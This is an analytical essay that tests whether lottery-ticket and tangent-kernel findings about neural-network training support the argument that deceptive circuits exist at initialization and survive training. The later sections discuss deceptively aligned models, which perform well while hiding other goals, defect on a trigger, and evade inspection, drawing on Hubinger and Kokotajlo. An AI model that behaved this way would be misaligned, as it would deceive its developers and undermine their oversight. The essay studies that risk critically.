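Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called it lazy training when a network stays close to its linear approximation throughout. Very wide networks can do this because each of their many weights needs to move only slightly for the combined effect to fit the data. But Chizat and colleagues showed that the cause is the scale of the model, which width affects only indirectly. For a squared loss, a network trains lazily if

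$$\kappa=\lVert f_0-y^*\rVert\;\frac{\lVert D^2f\rVert}{\lVert Df\rVert^2}\ll 1.$$

Here $\lVert f_0-y^*\rVert$ is the distance from the initial output to the right answers, $\lVert Df\rVert$ is the sensitivity of the output to the weights, and $\lVert D^2f\rVert$ is how quickly that sensitivity changes as the weights move. In the two-weight example, $\kappa$ is 0.08 for the target $0.6x$ and 1.2 for $2x$. Multiplying a model's output by a large constant makes almost any model lazy, as long as the output starts near zero.

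*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the conditions the exact theory requires: infinitely wide hidden layers, special scaling factors, an infinitely small learning rate, unlimited training time and weights that barely change. Nobody trains a network under these conditions, so the theory alone cannot show whether real networks are close enough for it to apply.

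### Gradient descent as random sampling

Wentworth's other claim is that training picks more or less at random among the tickets that fit. It rests on experiments in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). In the main one, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd digits from even ones until it classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images, treating each of the $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible lists of answers as a separate function. They repeated the training a million times with new initial weights and counted how often each function came up.

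They compared this with drawing random weights repeatedly, without gradient descent, and keeping only the networks that classify all 10,000 training images correctly. Doing this directly would take far too long, so they estimated the outcome with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches the outputs of infinitely wide random networks.

The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions found by both accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A few dozen functions made up 90% of each set. The average error rate on the test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for other architectures, other optimizers and a set of film reviews. They concluded that networks generalize well mainly because functions that generalize well are common among random networks that fit the training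 data, and that SGD adds only smaller corrections.

This agreement supports a kind of selection, but it is weaker evidence for Wentworth's version than it looks. Each of the million runs began with new random weights, so the counts describe how outcomes vary across initial networks. They don't show that any one initial network contained all the outcomes, or that training picked at random among them. The agreement also doesn't depend on the weights staying near their starting values.

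The same paper also compares SGD directly with the tangent kernel, and the result is less favourable. Every function that the kernel method produced in ten million samples also appeared under SGD. But in 34.2% of its runs, SGD ended up with a function that the kernel method never produced. Mingard and colleagues found this surprising and suspected that the cause was the infinitely small learning rate the kernel method assumes. The average error rates were close, at 1.69% and 1.88%, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

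### Why this version looked worse for safety

Demski thought his argument might still hold in Wentworth's version. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* quotes Kokotajlo's more pessimistic summary of that version. If training picks at random among the tickets with perfect scores, it is as likely to pick a deceptive ticket as any other. Kokotajlo expected high-scoring deceptive agents to outnumber high-scoring aligned ones, and so expected training to pick a deceptive one.

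But the experiments on random sampling don't support equal chances. Mingard and colleagues found that functions that fit the training data perfectly differ in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and that simple functions are much more likely. Anyone who argues from the number of deceptive tickets therefore also has to show that they are not vanishingly improbable, which depends on how simple they are.

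There is a second difficulty, which comes from the mathematics of the tangent space itself. If a network really did stay in its tangent space, gradient descent would not choose at random. Each update moves the weights along the derivatives at the training examples $x_a$, so the total change has the form

$$\Delta\theta=\sum_a c_a\,\nabla_\theta f(x_a;\theta_0)$$

for some numbers $c_a$. With a squared loss, only one change of this form fits all the data exactly, and it is the smallest change that does. In the six-weight network, it is neither of the two tickets that gave 0.48 and 0.45. It spreads the correction over all six weights, and its output is about 0.467. Given the same initial weights and the same data, gradient descent always arrives at this solution, so the only randomness is in the initial weights.

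Suppose that in Demski's two training runs on road signs, one ticket reads every sign correctly and another misreads signs with yellow stickers, and both fit the ordinary training data exactly. The two tickets then differ by a change to the weights that has no effect on any training example, and gradient descent on those examples never makes a change of that kind. The finished network's response to a sticker therefore depends on its random initial output and on how much learning carries over from ordinary signs, as measured by $K$. The response may well be wrong, but it isn't decided by a lottery between the tickets or by counting them. This version therefore breaks the last step of Demski's argument, where the malign ticket wins a tie, though it had seemed to rescue that step.

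The smallest solution could still be deceptive. If the training data were rich enough, the easiest way to fit them might involve a model of the training process. But that would depend on the data and the kernel, and it would need a separate argument.

It is also doubtful that a ticket in the tangent space is "already present" in any useful sense. A mask supplies one bit for each weight, whereas $\Delta\theta$ supplies a real number, so even more of the finished function may come from the search. The random network provides one derivative function per weight, and training has to find the coefficients. In the same way, the path of every thrown ball is some combination of 1, $t$ and $t^2$, but you can't predict from this where a particular ball will land.

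The claim still has some content, because if training stays in the tangent space and the finished network recognizes dogs, then some weighted sum of the random network's derivatives must track dogs. One commenter on Wentworth's post replaced the dog-detecting neuron with a weight whose derivative, as a function of the input image, detects dogs. The question is then whether a random network's derivatives are good enough to build such a detector from.

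### Kosoy's test

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a simple test of this version, which *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* lists among its ideas for further research. A researcher would initialize a network at random and find the point in its tangent space with the lowest loss. For a squared loss this means solving one large system of linear equations, and for many other losses efficient methods can provably solve the problem. Since many points will fit the data equally well, the researcher would also need a rule for choosing among them, such as preferring small changes. The last step would be to check whether the result is about as good as that of ordinary training.

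Chizat and colleagues had already done something close to this with widened image networks on CIFAR10.

| | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The gaps are about 28 and 34 percentage points. The linearized networks also did worse than some older methods that use fixed features, one of which reached 84.2%.

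This isn't quite Kosoy's test, because gradient descent never found the best point in the tangent space. A linear model with that many weights should be able to fit nearly all of its training images, but these models got only about 60% of them right. Chizat and colleagues blame poor conditioning, meaning training makes very slow progress in some directions. They mention a specially designed linearized network that avoids the problem and reached 77.4% accuracy. That suggests the tangent space contains better functions than gradient descent easily finds, though none as good as those ordinary training produces.

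More training doesn't seem to close the gap. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), the linearized networks were still significantly worse on a two-class version of CIFAR10 after training was extended from 100 to 200 epochs to give them more time. Greater width narrows the gap, as the theory predicts, but slowly. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) compares LeNet, a small image network, with its linearized version at up to 60 times the normal width. At the greatest width, the gap had become small on MNIST but was still about 13 points on CIFAR10.

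A fixed gap could be a matter of tuning, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, looked at how quickly errors fall as the number of training images $n$ grows. Conveniently for Wentworth's example, the task was to tell dogs from horses. The error fell roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, with these values of $\beta$:

| | $\beta$ | Reduction in error from ten times the data |
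|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.307 | 51% |
| Tangent kernel of the same network at initialization | 0.185 | 35% |
| Tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 39% |

The ordinary network's advantage therefore grows with the amount of data. It kept its lead when Vyas and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide or 16 times as wide, and when they changed the learning rate within a practical range. A higher learning rate increased the lead. When they held the number of training images at 4,000 and kept widening the network, its accuracy improved at first, then got worse as it approached the infinitely wide kernel. At least under the scaling they used, widening a network can make Wentworth's picture fit it better while making it less accurate.

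### When the tangent space becomes useful

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) asked how much ordinary training a network needs before its tangent space contains a good solution. They trained a ResNet-20 normally on CIFAR10 or CIFAR100 for some number of epochs, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point and continued training within the new tangent space.

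Linearized training that began after three or four epochs of ordinary training reached a final error at most a third of what it reached from the random weights. When it began after 30 to 90 epochs, it did about as well as ordinary training for the full 200. The learning rate was not the only reason for the early gap. When Fort and colleagues switched within the first few epochs to either linearized training or ordinary training at a very low learning rate, ordinary training still did better.

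The timing matches the stability experiments on pruned networks. In the same runs, copies of the network stopped diverging into separate valleys of the loss landscape after two or three epochs, about when the kernel stopped changing rapidly. For a basin argument, the tangent space most relevant to the finished network is therefore the one at $\theta_k$, after training has already changed what the network contains.

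Researchers disagree about how long the kernel keeps changing. Fort and colleagues saw rapid change followed by slow, steady change. Vyas and colleagues found settings in which the kernel kept improving at a constant rate through most of training. In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026), a vision transformer's kernel changed sharply during the first 50 epochs and had mostly settled by epoch 200 of 800, though this measurement used only ten training points. If the kernel settles late, the final phase of training could still be nearly linear, but the tickets in that phase are not the ones from initialization.

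### Feature learning

Linearized networks mainly lack feature learning. Definitions vary, but according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), everyone agrees that feature learning at least requires hidden neurons to respond differently to the same input than they did at initialization. In a lazy network, all the weights move a little and the output changes a lot, but each hidden neuron computes almost the same function as it did at initialization.

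Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 200 neurons that learns to copy a network of three. When they multiply the output by 0.1, the 200 neurons' weights grow and cluster around the directions of the three neurons. When they multiply it by 30, the loss still falls, but the weights barely move and no neuron comes to resemble any of the three. They compare the second case to bending a material slightly, which leaves its internal structure intact, and the first to bending it so far that the structure changes.

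Circuits would be hard to find in the lazy case. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues described have weights that visibly follow the shape of a curve, unlike random weights. A network that had stayed in its initial tangent space would presumably contain neither these detectors nor a comparably clear goal-pursuing circuit formed during training. Its behaviour could still be harmful, but it would come from the sum of a huge number of tiny changes to random features.

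Feature learning also affects what a network does on new inputs. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes small networks that learned XOR (yes if exactly one of two conditions holds) with some of the inputs held out. Only the networks that learned features gave the right answers on the held-out inputs. Since the deception argument is entirely about behaviour on inputs outside the training data, a model of training that mispredicts this behaviour is a poor basis for it.

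Feature learning changes the tickets, meaning the functions that training supposedly picks from, so training of this kind is closer to construction than to selection. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) tracks how well the kernel lines up with the right answers as training proceeds. Among networks that started from the same initial weights and reached the same loss, those trained with larger learning rates showed larger increases in the kernel's alignment with those answers.

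### Large language models

One commenter under *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* wrote that the claim about weights hardly moving had become less true as architectures changed, and doubted that it applied to the latest language models. The commenter added that Wentworth's objection to pruning still holds. Another replied that appealing to new architectures was unnecessary, because the linear approximation already does substantially worse for ordinary fully connected networks.

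Recent theory gives a reason to side with the doubters, since size alone doesn't confine training to the tangent space. Wentworth's argument relied on networks becoming lazier as they get larger, but Simon and colleagues explain that this depends on how their initial weights and outputs scale with width. If the final layer shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, an infinitely wide network is lazy. If it shrinks in proportion to one over the width, the other weights have to move more to compensate, and the network learns features however wide it is. Simon and colleagues say it is widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features, and they regard the lazy limit as the wrong one to study.

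The evidence from language models is less direct. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) studies how the choice of optimizer affects learning in a model with fixed random features, but notes that the features of real networks adapt. It also reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, has shown substantial advantages at moderate scale but smaller ones in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It suggests one possible explanation, which is that as models grow, feature learning increasingly does what the optimizer would otherwise have to do. If this speculation is right, language models move away from the lazy regime as they get larger.

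None of these results compares a large language model trained from random weights with its own linearized version, so the size of the gap between the two is unknown. The best evidence for near-linear training in language models comes from fine-tuning, where the tangent space is that of a pretrained network.

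## How initial weights influence which neurons and features win

Even when a network learns its features during training, its random initial weights may affect which neurons end up computing them. This is a weaker kind of selection than the one Wentworth described, because no finished circuit or function has to exist before training. Some neurons start in a better position than others, and training magnifies the difference. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, works out how this can happen and proposes it as the mechanism behind Frankle and Carbin's untested conjecture.

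### A race between neurons

Pinson studies networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. You can picture a hidden neuron's incoming weights as an arrow whose direction determines which inputs the neuron responds to and whose length determines how strongly it responds. The outgoing weights form a second arrow. Pinson tracks how gradient descent changes the directions and lengths of these arrows, and identifies the principles of alignment, unlocking and racing.

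Alignment means that each neuron's incoming weights, viewed as an arrow, turn toward a target direction. Early in training, the network gives both classes about equal odds on every example, so all its errors are about the same size. During this period, a neuron's target is the sum of the examples from the first class that activate it, minus the sum of the examples from the second class that activate it. If pictures in the first class tend to be brighter at the top, the target gives positive weight to the top pixels.

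Unlocking concerns how quickly the arrows get longer. While an arrow points far from its target, gradient descent mostly turns it and hardly lengthens it. The ratio of turning to lengthening goes roughly with the tangent of the angle between them, which is 5.7 at 80 degrees and 0.18 at 10 degrees. Once the arrow is fairly close to its target, the neuron starts to grow in earnest. Write $a$ for the length of the incoming arrow times the length of the outgoing one, and $\delta$ for the remaining angle. Just before the loss falls,

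$$a(t)\approx a(0)\,e^{\,c\,t\cos\delta},$$

where $c$ combines the learning rate with the strength of the signal from the data. Take two neurons of equal size at angles of 26 and 53 degrees, whose cosines are 0.9 and 0.6. When $ct$ reaches 10, the first has grown by a factor of about 8,100 and the second by a factor of about 400, so the first is now 20 times as large. (The formula treats the angles as fixed, although both neurons would in fact keep turning.)

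The neurons that grow first correct most of the errors, and $c$ shrinks as the errors do. This leaves little error for the slower neurons to correct, so they stop growing and stay behind, even though nothing pushes them back.

Pinson tested the account on 200 greyscale photographs from CIFAR10, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network had 250 hidden neurons and very small initial weights. A neuron's angle to its target at step zero predicted its final size "to a large degree", and its angle at step 500, before the loss fell, predicted it very well. Pinson shows both relationships in scatter plots but gives no correlation coefficients. Training had already turned the neurons by step 500, so the better prediction uses angles from a network that was no longer random.

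The exponential pattern was less distinct with initial weights of a conventional size, and less distinct again with 2,000 photographs instead of 200, though the angles still predicted final size. In the first experiment, Pinson could merge near-identical neurons until only 150 remained, and the loss rose by just 0.1%. In the other two, merging neurons did noticeable harm. Pinson expects complicated data to produce milder races in general, because it creates more target directions and leaves fewer neurons competing for each. The result can also change once the loss starts to fall, because the targets then move, and a neuron that began in a bad position may end up in a good one.

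The initial weights influence which neurons matter, but the targets come from the training data. In Demski's two training runs, a neuron that happens to respond to yellow stickers therefore has a head start in T′ but not in T, which contains no stickers.

### Competing frequencies in modular addition

Pinson's race decides which neurons grow, and experiments on modular addition show something similar for whole features. Modular addition works like addition on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. Networks often learn this task by arranging the numbers in a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. With $p$ numbers, the circle of frequency $k$ puts the number $t$ at the angle $2\pi kt/p$. For $p=59$ there are 29 such circles, which differ only in the order of the numbers around them.

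Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, asked which circles a network ends up using. Their networks represented each number by a list of trainable values, called its embedding. A random embedding contains a little of every circle, just as noise is a mixture of pure tones. After training, three to five circles remained and the rest had shrunk to almost nothing.

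Ding and colleagues tested whether starting strength mattered by training 50 times from each of ten initial embeddings, varying the other initial weights and the training examples. The correlation between a circle's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. When they made one circle much stronger than the others before training, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. This intervention is better evidence for selection than most of the pruning results, because changing one part of the initialization changed the outcome.

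Initial strength still affects only the probability that a circle survives. In another test, Ding and colleagues gave two circles substantial strength and reduced all the others to almost zero. The strongest always survived, but sometimes a near-zero circle grew back and survived instead of the second-strongest. A simple classifier that used each circle's initial strength and how fast it changed over the first four steps told survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. If four circles out of 29 survive, predicting that every circle will die is right 86% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means much more if the test contained equal numbers of survivors and failures.

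The competition also depends on weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training. Without it, every circle survived and the network failed on new examples. Ding and colleagues removed all but one, two or three circles from a trained network, and the loss came close to zero only when three remained, so no single circle in the random embedding was a solution by itself.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, looked inside individual neurons. They trained a network of 512 neurons with $p=23$, which allows 11 frequencies. Each neuron began with a mixture of all 11 and ended with one. Write $\alpha$ for a frequency's strength in the neuron's incoming weights, $\beta$ for its strength in the outgoing weights, and $D$ for how far the two waves are out of step. While the weights are small,

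$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D.$$

Training also brings the waves into step, so $D$ moves toward zero. Growth depends on existing strength, which means that an early lead widens. In the simplest case, with $D=0$ and $\alpha=\sqrt2\,\beta$, the solution is $\beta(t)=\beta_0/(1-2p\beta_0t)$. Suppose that two frequencies start at strengths of 1 and 0.8. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 2.9, and when the first reaches 100, the second is still below 4. (The equations stop holding once the weights are large, so nothing really grows without limit.)

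In this early phase the frequencies grow in parallel without slowing one another, and one pulls ahead. He and colleagues observed that the winner usually starts relatively strong and nearly in step. Their proof covers frequencies that start equally strong, in which case the one closest to being in step wins. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis from clock arithmetic to other operations on a finite set. For operations where the order of the two inputs doesn't matter, the component that dominates a neuron at the start almost surely wins.

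These are the clearest cases in which a random network contains identifiable candidates and training picks among them by their initial strength. But the candidates are interchangeable. With 512 neurons, all 11 frequencies turn up somewhere in the network, and it adds correctly regardless of which neuron has which frequency. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Neel Nanda worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113 and noted that each of the 56 possible frequencies gives its own solution, with quite different weights. The deception argument depends on initial weights deciding between candidates that behave differently on new inputs. The main analysis by He and colleagues used networks trained on every possible pair of numbers, so there were no new inputs.

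### Footholds for circuits with two parts

A frequency can start out weak and grow, but the two components of an induction circuit are useless without each other. Nanda suggested that a rough version of one component helps the other begin to form. He was studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, starts to get new ones right.

Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later says "Harry" again. An attention head called the previous-token head marks each word with the word before it, so "Potter" is marked with "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a second head, called the induction head, attends to the word marked with "Harry" and predicts that "Potter" will come next. In a random network, no head reliably attends to the previous word, but a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the words so far will still add a little information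 about "Harry" to "Potter". An induction head that uses this weak signal predicts slightly better than one with no signal, which gives gradient descent something to improve.

A toy model shows why the gain would then come suddenly. Let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths of the two parts, and let their product $uv$ be the benefit. The gradient for $u$ is then $v$, and the gradient for $v$ is $u$. If both start at exactly zero, neither changes. If both start at 0.01, they grow as $0.01e^t$ and reach 1 after 4.6 units of time, with half of that growth in the last 0.7 units. Starting ten times weaker, at 0.001, only delays this to 6.9 units. Even a start of 0.01 and −0.005, where the two parts together do slight harm, still ends with both parts growing, because the stronger part pushes the weaker one above zero.

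The foothold can therefore be very weak, since its size affects mainly the timing.

Nanda considered two other explanations. The network might change at random until it happens to form part of a circuit, or one part might first develop because it is useful for something else, as a light-sensitive patch of skin might come before an eye. He thought the second explanation was incomplete, because induction circuits also formed in a task where it seemed impossible. He trained a transformer on sequences of random symbols in which one stretch appeared twice. Outside the repetition, the previous symbol doesn't help predict the next one, so a previous-token head isn't useful there by itself. He expected all three explanations to be partly right, and the lottery-ticket one to explain most of how circuits form.

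A reader asked Nanda how to tell a lottery ticket from a random walk, and he agreed that it was hard and that the evidence was fairly weak. A ticket present at initialization looks much like one that forms by chance in the first 200 steps of training. His favourite evidence came from modular addition, where the trained embedding forms a circle along two directions and the untrained embedding is already roughly circular along the same two. This suggests that training amplified existing structure, although those directions can only be identified from the trained network. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* adds that Nanda's explanation assumes the lottery ticket conjecture, so the explanation's appeal is not evidence that the conjecture is true.

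Later work on induction heads fits parts of his account. Barez and colleagues describe language models whose induction heads appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of a word). Before that, the models relied on how common each token was and did not benefit from earlier repetition. Any advantage the random weights provided therefore produced no visible ability for billions of tokens. When researchers built the previous-token step into the attention calculation, the circuit could form within a single layer.

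Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, saw the same timing in a small transformer, where the loss dropped suddenly as induction circuits formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%. When they cut the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output but kept those heads' contribution to the second layer, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. At least in the finished network, the first layer's heads were useful almost entirely through the second layer, as Nanda's account assumes.

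Neither result shows that the initial weights determined the outcome. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They studied attention-only transformers on artificial tasks that more than one induction circuit can solve. The initial weights determined which circuit won, and the boundaries between the starting points that favour each circuit were sharp, so a tiny difference in the random weights near a boundary would change the outcome.

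Musat and colleagues come closest in the literature to showing that initial weights determine which multi-step circuit a network learns, but they studied a simplified setting. They describe a network by a handful of coordinates, each representing a meaningful step, such as matching a position with the one before it. They proved that a network that fits this description at the start of training continues to fit it, but they have only experimental evidence that training brings other networks to fit it.

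In larger models, an attention head that wins early in training may not stay in the final circuit. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten saved versions of each of three language models with about a billion active parameters. By 0.3% to 2% of the way through training, a screening test could already find two thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit. But the heads that passed the test when the circuit formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third, measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either set. Both figures can hold if many early heads drop out. For example, an early set of 15 and a final set of 9 could share 6 heads, which is two thirds of the final set but a third of the 18 heads in total.

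Some of this turnover comes from how the heads were measured, since some that stopped passing the test still contributed to the circuit in another role. Other early heads stopped contributing. Xu's comparison starts when the circuit forms, so it doesn't directly measure the influence of the random weights, but it does suggest that a head that takes on a role at that point can lose that role later.

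### What random features can do on their own

Some features hardly need to compete during training, because random weights produce them by chance. For example, a filter that looks at two neighbouring pixels with weights of 0.8 and −0.7 outputs 0.1 on an evenly bright patch and 0.8 where a bright pixel meets a dark one. This makes it a crude edge detector. Half of all random two-pixel filters are of this kind, because they only need weights of opposite sign.

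More specific patterns quickly become rare. The chance that a random filter's nine weights all have particular signs is one in 512, so a layer with several hundred filters has a fair chance of containing one that does. For a pattern of 100 pixels, the odds are one in $2^{100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. A useful feature doesn't need every sign to be right, but more specific features are still rarer. This supports Wentworth's view that random networks may well contain edge detectors but almost certainly don't contain dog detectors.

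In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues found that random convolutional filters, combined with a few fixed processing steps, worked almost as well as learned ones for recognizing objects. Their networks had only two or three learned layers, and their dataset, Caltech-101, was small. A reader cited this result against Wentworth, who replied that it fitted his view because the deeper parts of a network would still need training.

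Ding and colleagues tried something similar with modular addition, freezing the random embeddings and training only the layers after them. The networks did sharply better once each embedding had more values than the 59 numbers in the task. Ding and colleagues explain that above that size, a suitable weighted sum of the random values can produce a perfect circle of any frequency. By the same algebra, a weighted sum can also produce any other arrangement of the 59 numbers, including useless ones, so the trained layers still have to learn the weights that produce a circle.

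In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas froze the inner layers of transformers at their random initial values and trained only the layers that encode the input and decode the output. These networks still learned modular addition, decimal addition, parenthesis matching and recall of items from earlier in a sequence. This result is stronger than the one for image filters because some of these tasks take several steps and nobody deleted or adjusted any inner connections.

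A transformer that succeeds with a trained encoding and random layers still leaves open how much of the computation was there before training. Training determines what signal each symbol sends into the random layers, and it can find signals that those layers happen to combine usefully. Like a mask, the encoding carries information from training. With a random encoding, the same transformer would not add the numbers or check the parentheses in ordinary text.

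### From simple features to planning

An agent that plans needs several parts, including some representation of its situation, a way to predict the effects of its actions and a way to compare them. We can extend the two-part toy model to see how needing more parts affects the foothold. If $n$ parts are useful only when all of them work, the gradient for each part is the product of the strengths of the other $n-1$. If every part starts at a strength of 0.01, the time to reach full strength is as follows:

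| Number of parts | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 4 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 25 million |

A weak initial version of a circuit is only slightly worse than a strong one if the circuit has two parts, but it is practically worthless if the circuit has six. The difference is less severe in real circuits, where partial versions often help a bit. Still, the table suggests that assuming a large network has a faint version of everything doesn't justify extrapolating from induction heads to planning.

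Networks do learn computations with many steps, so they presumably learn them some other way. Nanda's comparison with the eye seems more promising here than lottery tickets. Training could develop one part because it helps with an easier task, and that part could then make the next one easier to learn. Random weights would still affect the early stages, and perhaps which of several routes the network takes. But the later stages would build on features that training had created, so inspecting the network before its first update would not reveal those features.

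## Whether a deceptive circuit present at the start would survive training

Even if a random network contains a deceptive circuit, that circuit still has to survive many thousands of updates and end up controlling the output. In his pessimistic summary of the tangent-space version, Kokotajlo gives it a good chance, because he expects deceptive tickets to outnumber aligned ones among those that fit the data perfectly, and he expects training to pick among these at random.

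Write $D$ for the deceptive tickets that fit the data, $A$ for the aligned ones, and $r_i$ for how readily training arrives at ticket $i$. Then

$$P(\text{deceptive})=\frac{\sum_{i\in D}r_i}{\sum_{i\in D}r_i+\sum_{i\in A}r_i}.$$

If every $r_i$ is the same, this reduces to $|D|/(|D|+|A|)$, and only the number of tickets of each kind matters. That argument assumes equal chances, which the random-sampling experiments by Mingard and colleagues don't support. Because all the surviving tickets fit the training data equally well, we can't work out the values of $r_i$ from the data and have to work them out from how training works.

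### Random choice and a race

Take ten tickets that all answer every training example correctly. One is honest and starts with a strength of 0.02. The other nine are deceptive, start at 0.01 each, and all misbehave in response to the same trigger. Each ticket contributes to the network's output in proportion to its strength, and training stops when the strengths add up to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

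| How training treats the tickets | Honest ticket | Nine deceptive tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one at random | 10% chance | 90% chance |
| Each grows in proportion to its strength | 18% of the output | 82% of the output |
| Each grows in proportion to the square of its strength | 82% of the output | 18% of the output |

In the second row, all the tickets grow by the same factor, so the honest one keeps its initial share of 0.02/0.11. The third row uses the kind of growth that He and colleagues found for frequencies in modular addition, where an early lead widens. By the time the strengths add up to 1, the honest ticket is at 0.82 and each deceptive ticket is at about 0.02. When the trigger appears, the network misbehaves in the second row and behaves well in the third.

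A deceptive ticket with the head start would win the race just as decisively as an honest one. If all ten strengths came at random from the same distribution, the strongest ticket would be deceptive nine times out of ten, the same as under random choice. The race makes a deceptive winner less likely only if deceptive tickets tend to start weaker than honest ones, which they probably would if deception requires more working parts.

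The second row also bears on Kokotajlo's suggestion to Demski that benign tickets might outnumber the deceptive one and control the network's behaviour. His suggestion makes sense only if training keeps a mixture of tickets, but in a mixture it goes further than he took it. Suppose each of the nine deceptive tickets has its own trigger. On any one of those triggers, one ticket with 9% of the output misbehaves while the other nine answer correctly. The network therefore behaves well even though deceptive tickets supply most of its output. The variety that makes deceptive tickets numerous also makes them override one another's misbehaviour. The exception would be tickets with different goals that all detect the same good moment to stop cooperating.

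### How much deception it takes

The other main objection is that a weak tendency to deceive earns nothing, as with the bad liar in the discussion under Demski's post, so training might remove it before it could protect itself. One can put this as a formula. Let $s$ be the strength of the tendency, and suppose that it changes the loss by

$$\Delta L = cs-bs^2.$$

The first term is the loss the tendency adds, for example through wasted computation or misjudged lies. The second is the loss it removes, which grows with the square of $s$ because a motive to deceive helps only when combined with the skill to do it. Gradient descent shrinks $s$ when it is below $c/2b$ and increases it when it is above. With $c=0.1$ and $b=1$, the threshold is 0.05, so a tendency that starts at 0.01 disappears, while one that starts at 0.06 becomes dominant.

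The induction circuit in the earlier two-part model had no such disadvantage, which is why even a slight initial presence was enough. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a report on the subject, gives reasons to expect that a deceptive circuit would have one. A deceptive model has to work out why it should perform well and keep checking whether it is time to stop. Before it understands that it is in training, any goal that leads it to sacrifice reward is also a disadvantage.

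The reader who raised the objection also doubted that Demski's conclusion rules out a safe basin. Even if every network starts with some deceptiveness, developers could try to keep training away from the region where it dominates. The base case would then be that the network starts far enough below the threshold, rather than that it contains no deception.

Here, as with the outnumbering objection, Demski answered that anyone making a basin argument has to establish the base case for their own method. His caution is reasonable because, if developers use the model's answers about itself to help choose each update, a deceptive part that biases those answers could lower its own cost and therefore the threshold. Nobody in the exchange estimated $c$ or $b$ for any method.

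### High and low path dependence

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that training is likely to produce deception in both of two simplified scenarios, high and low path dependence. With high path dependence, runs of the same training process can produce very different models, depending on what each happens to learn early. With low path dependence, they converge on essentially the same simple solution. His evidence for high path dependence includes reinforcement learning, where one run may succeed while another with an identical set-up fails. His evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, where networks eventually arrive at an exact algorithm, and the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling. He leans slightly toward low path dependence and allows for cases in between.

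In both worlds he assumes training so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then perform perfectly, and he compares them to three people who follow the Bible:

- An internally aligned model is like Jesus, who wants the same things as God.
- A corrigibly aligned model is like Martin Luther, who wants to find out what the Bible requires and do it.
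- A deceptively aligned model is like Blaise Pascal, who has other interests but obeys to avoid hell.

With high path dependence, the order of events matters. Early on, a model picks up rough substitutes for the real goal. For example, an agent trained in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of going for the coin. To become internally aligned, the model would have to perfect these substitutes before it understood that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because improving the substitutes brings diminishing returns and gradient descent will improve the model's knowledge of the world at the same time. To become corrigibly aligned, the model would need an accurate pointer to what the developers want, and pointers go wrong easily, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a human.

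He thinks deception takes a smaller change, because gradient descent only has to extend the existing substitute into a long-term goal. If a model has the long-term goal of getting coins and can recognize that it is in training, it can infer that it should do what its developers want for now. Its performance then improves at once, and the content of its goal no longer affects the loss, so there is little training pressure to correct it.

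This account avoids the competence threshold, because the model has already learned, for other reasons, to plan and to understand training. But in this account, training builds the deceptive circuit. Hubinger, who expects deception by default, says that developers could usefully inspect a model early in training, because nothing deceptive would be trying to hide from them yet. That contradicts the claim that deceptive circuits are present from the first update.

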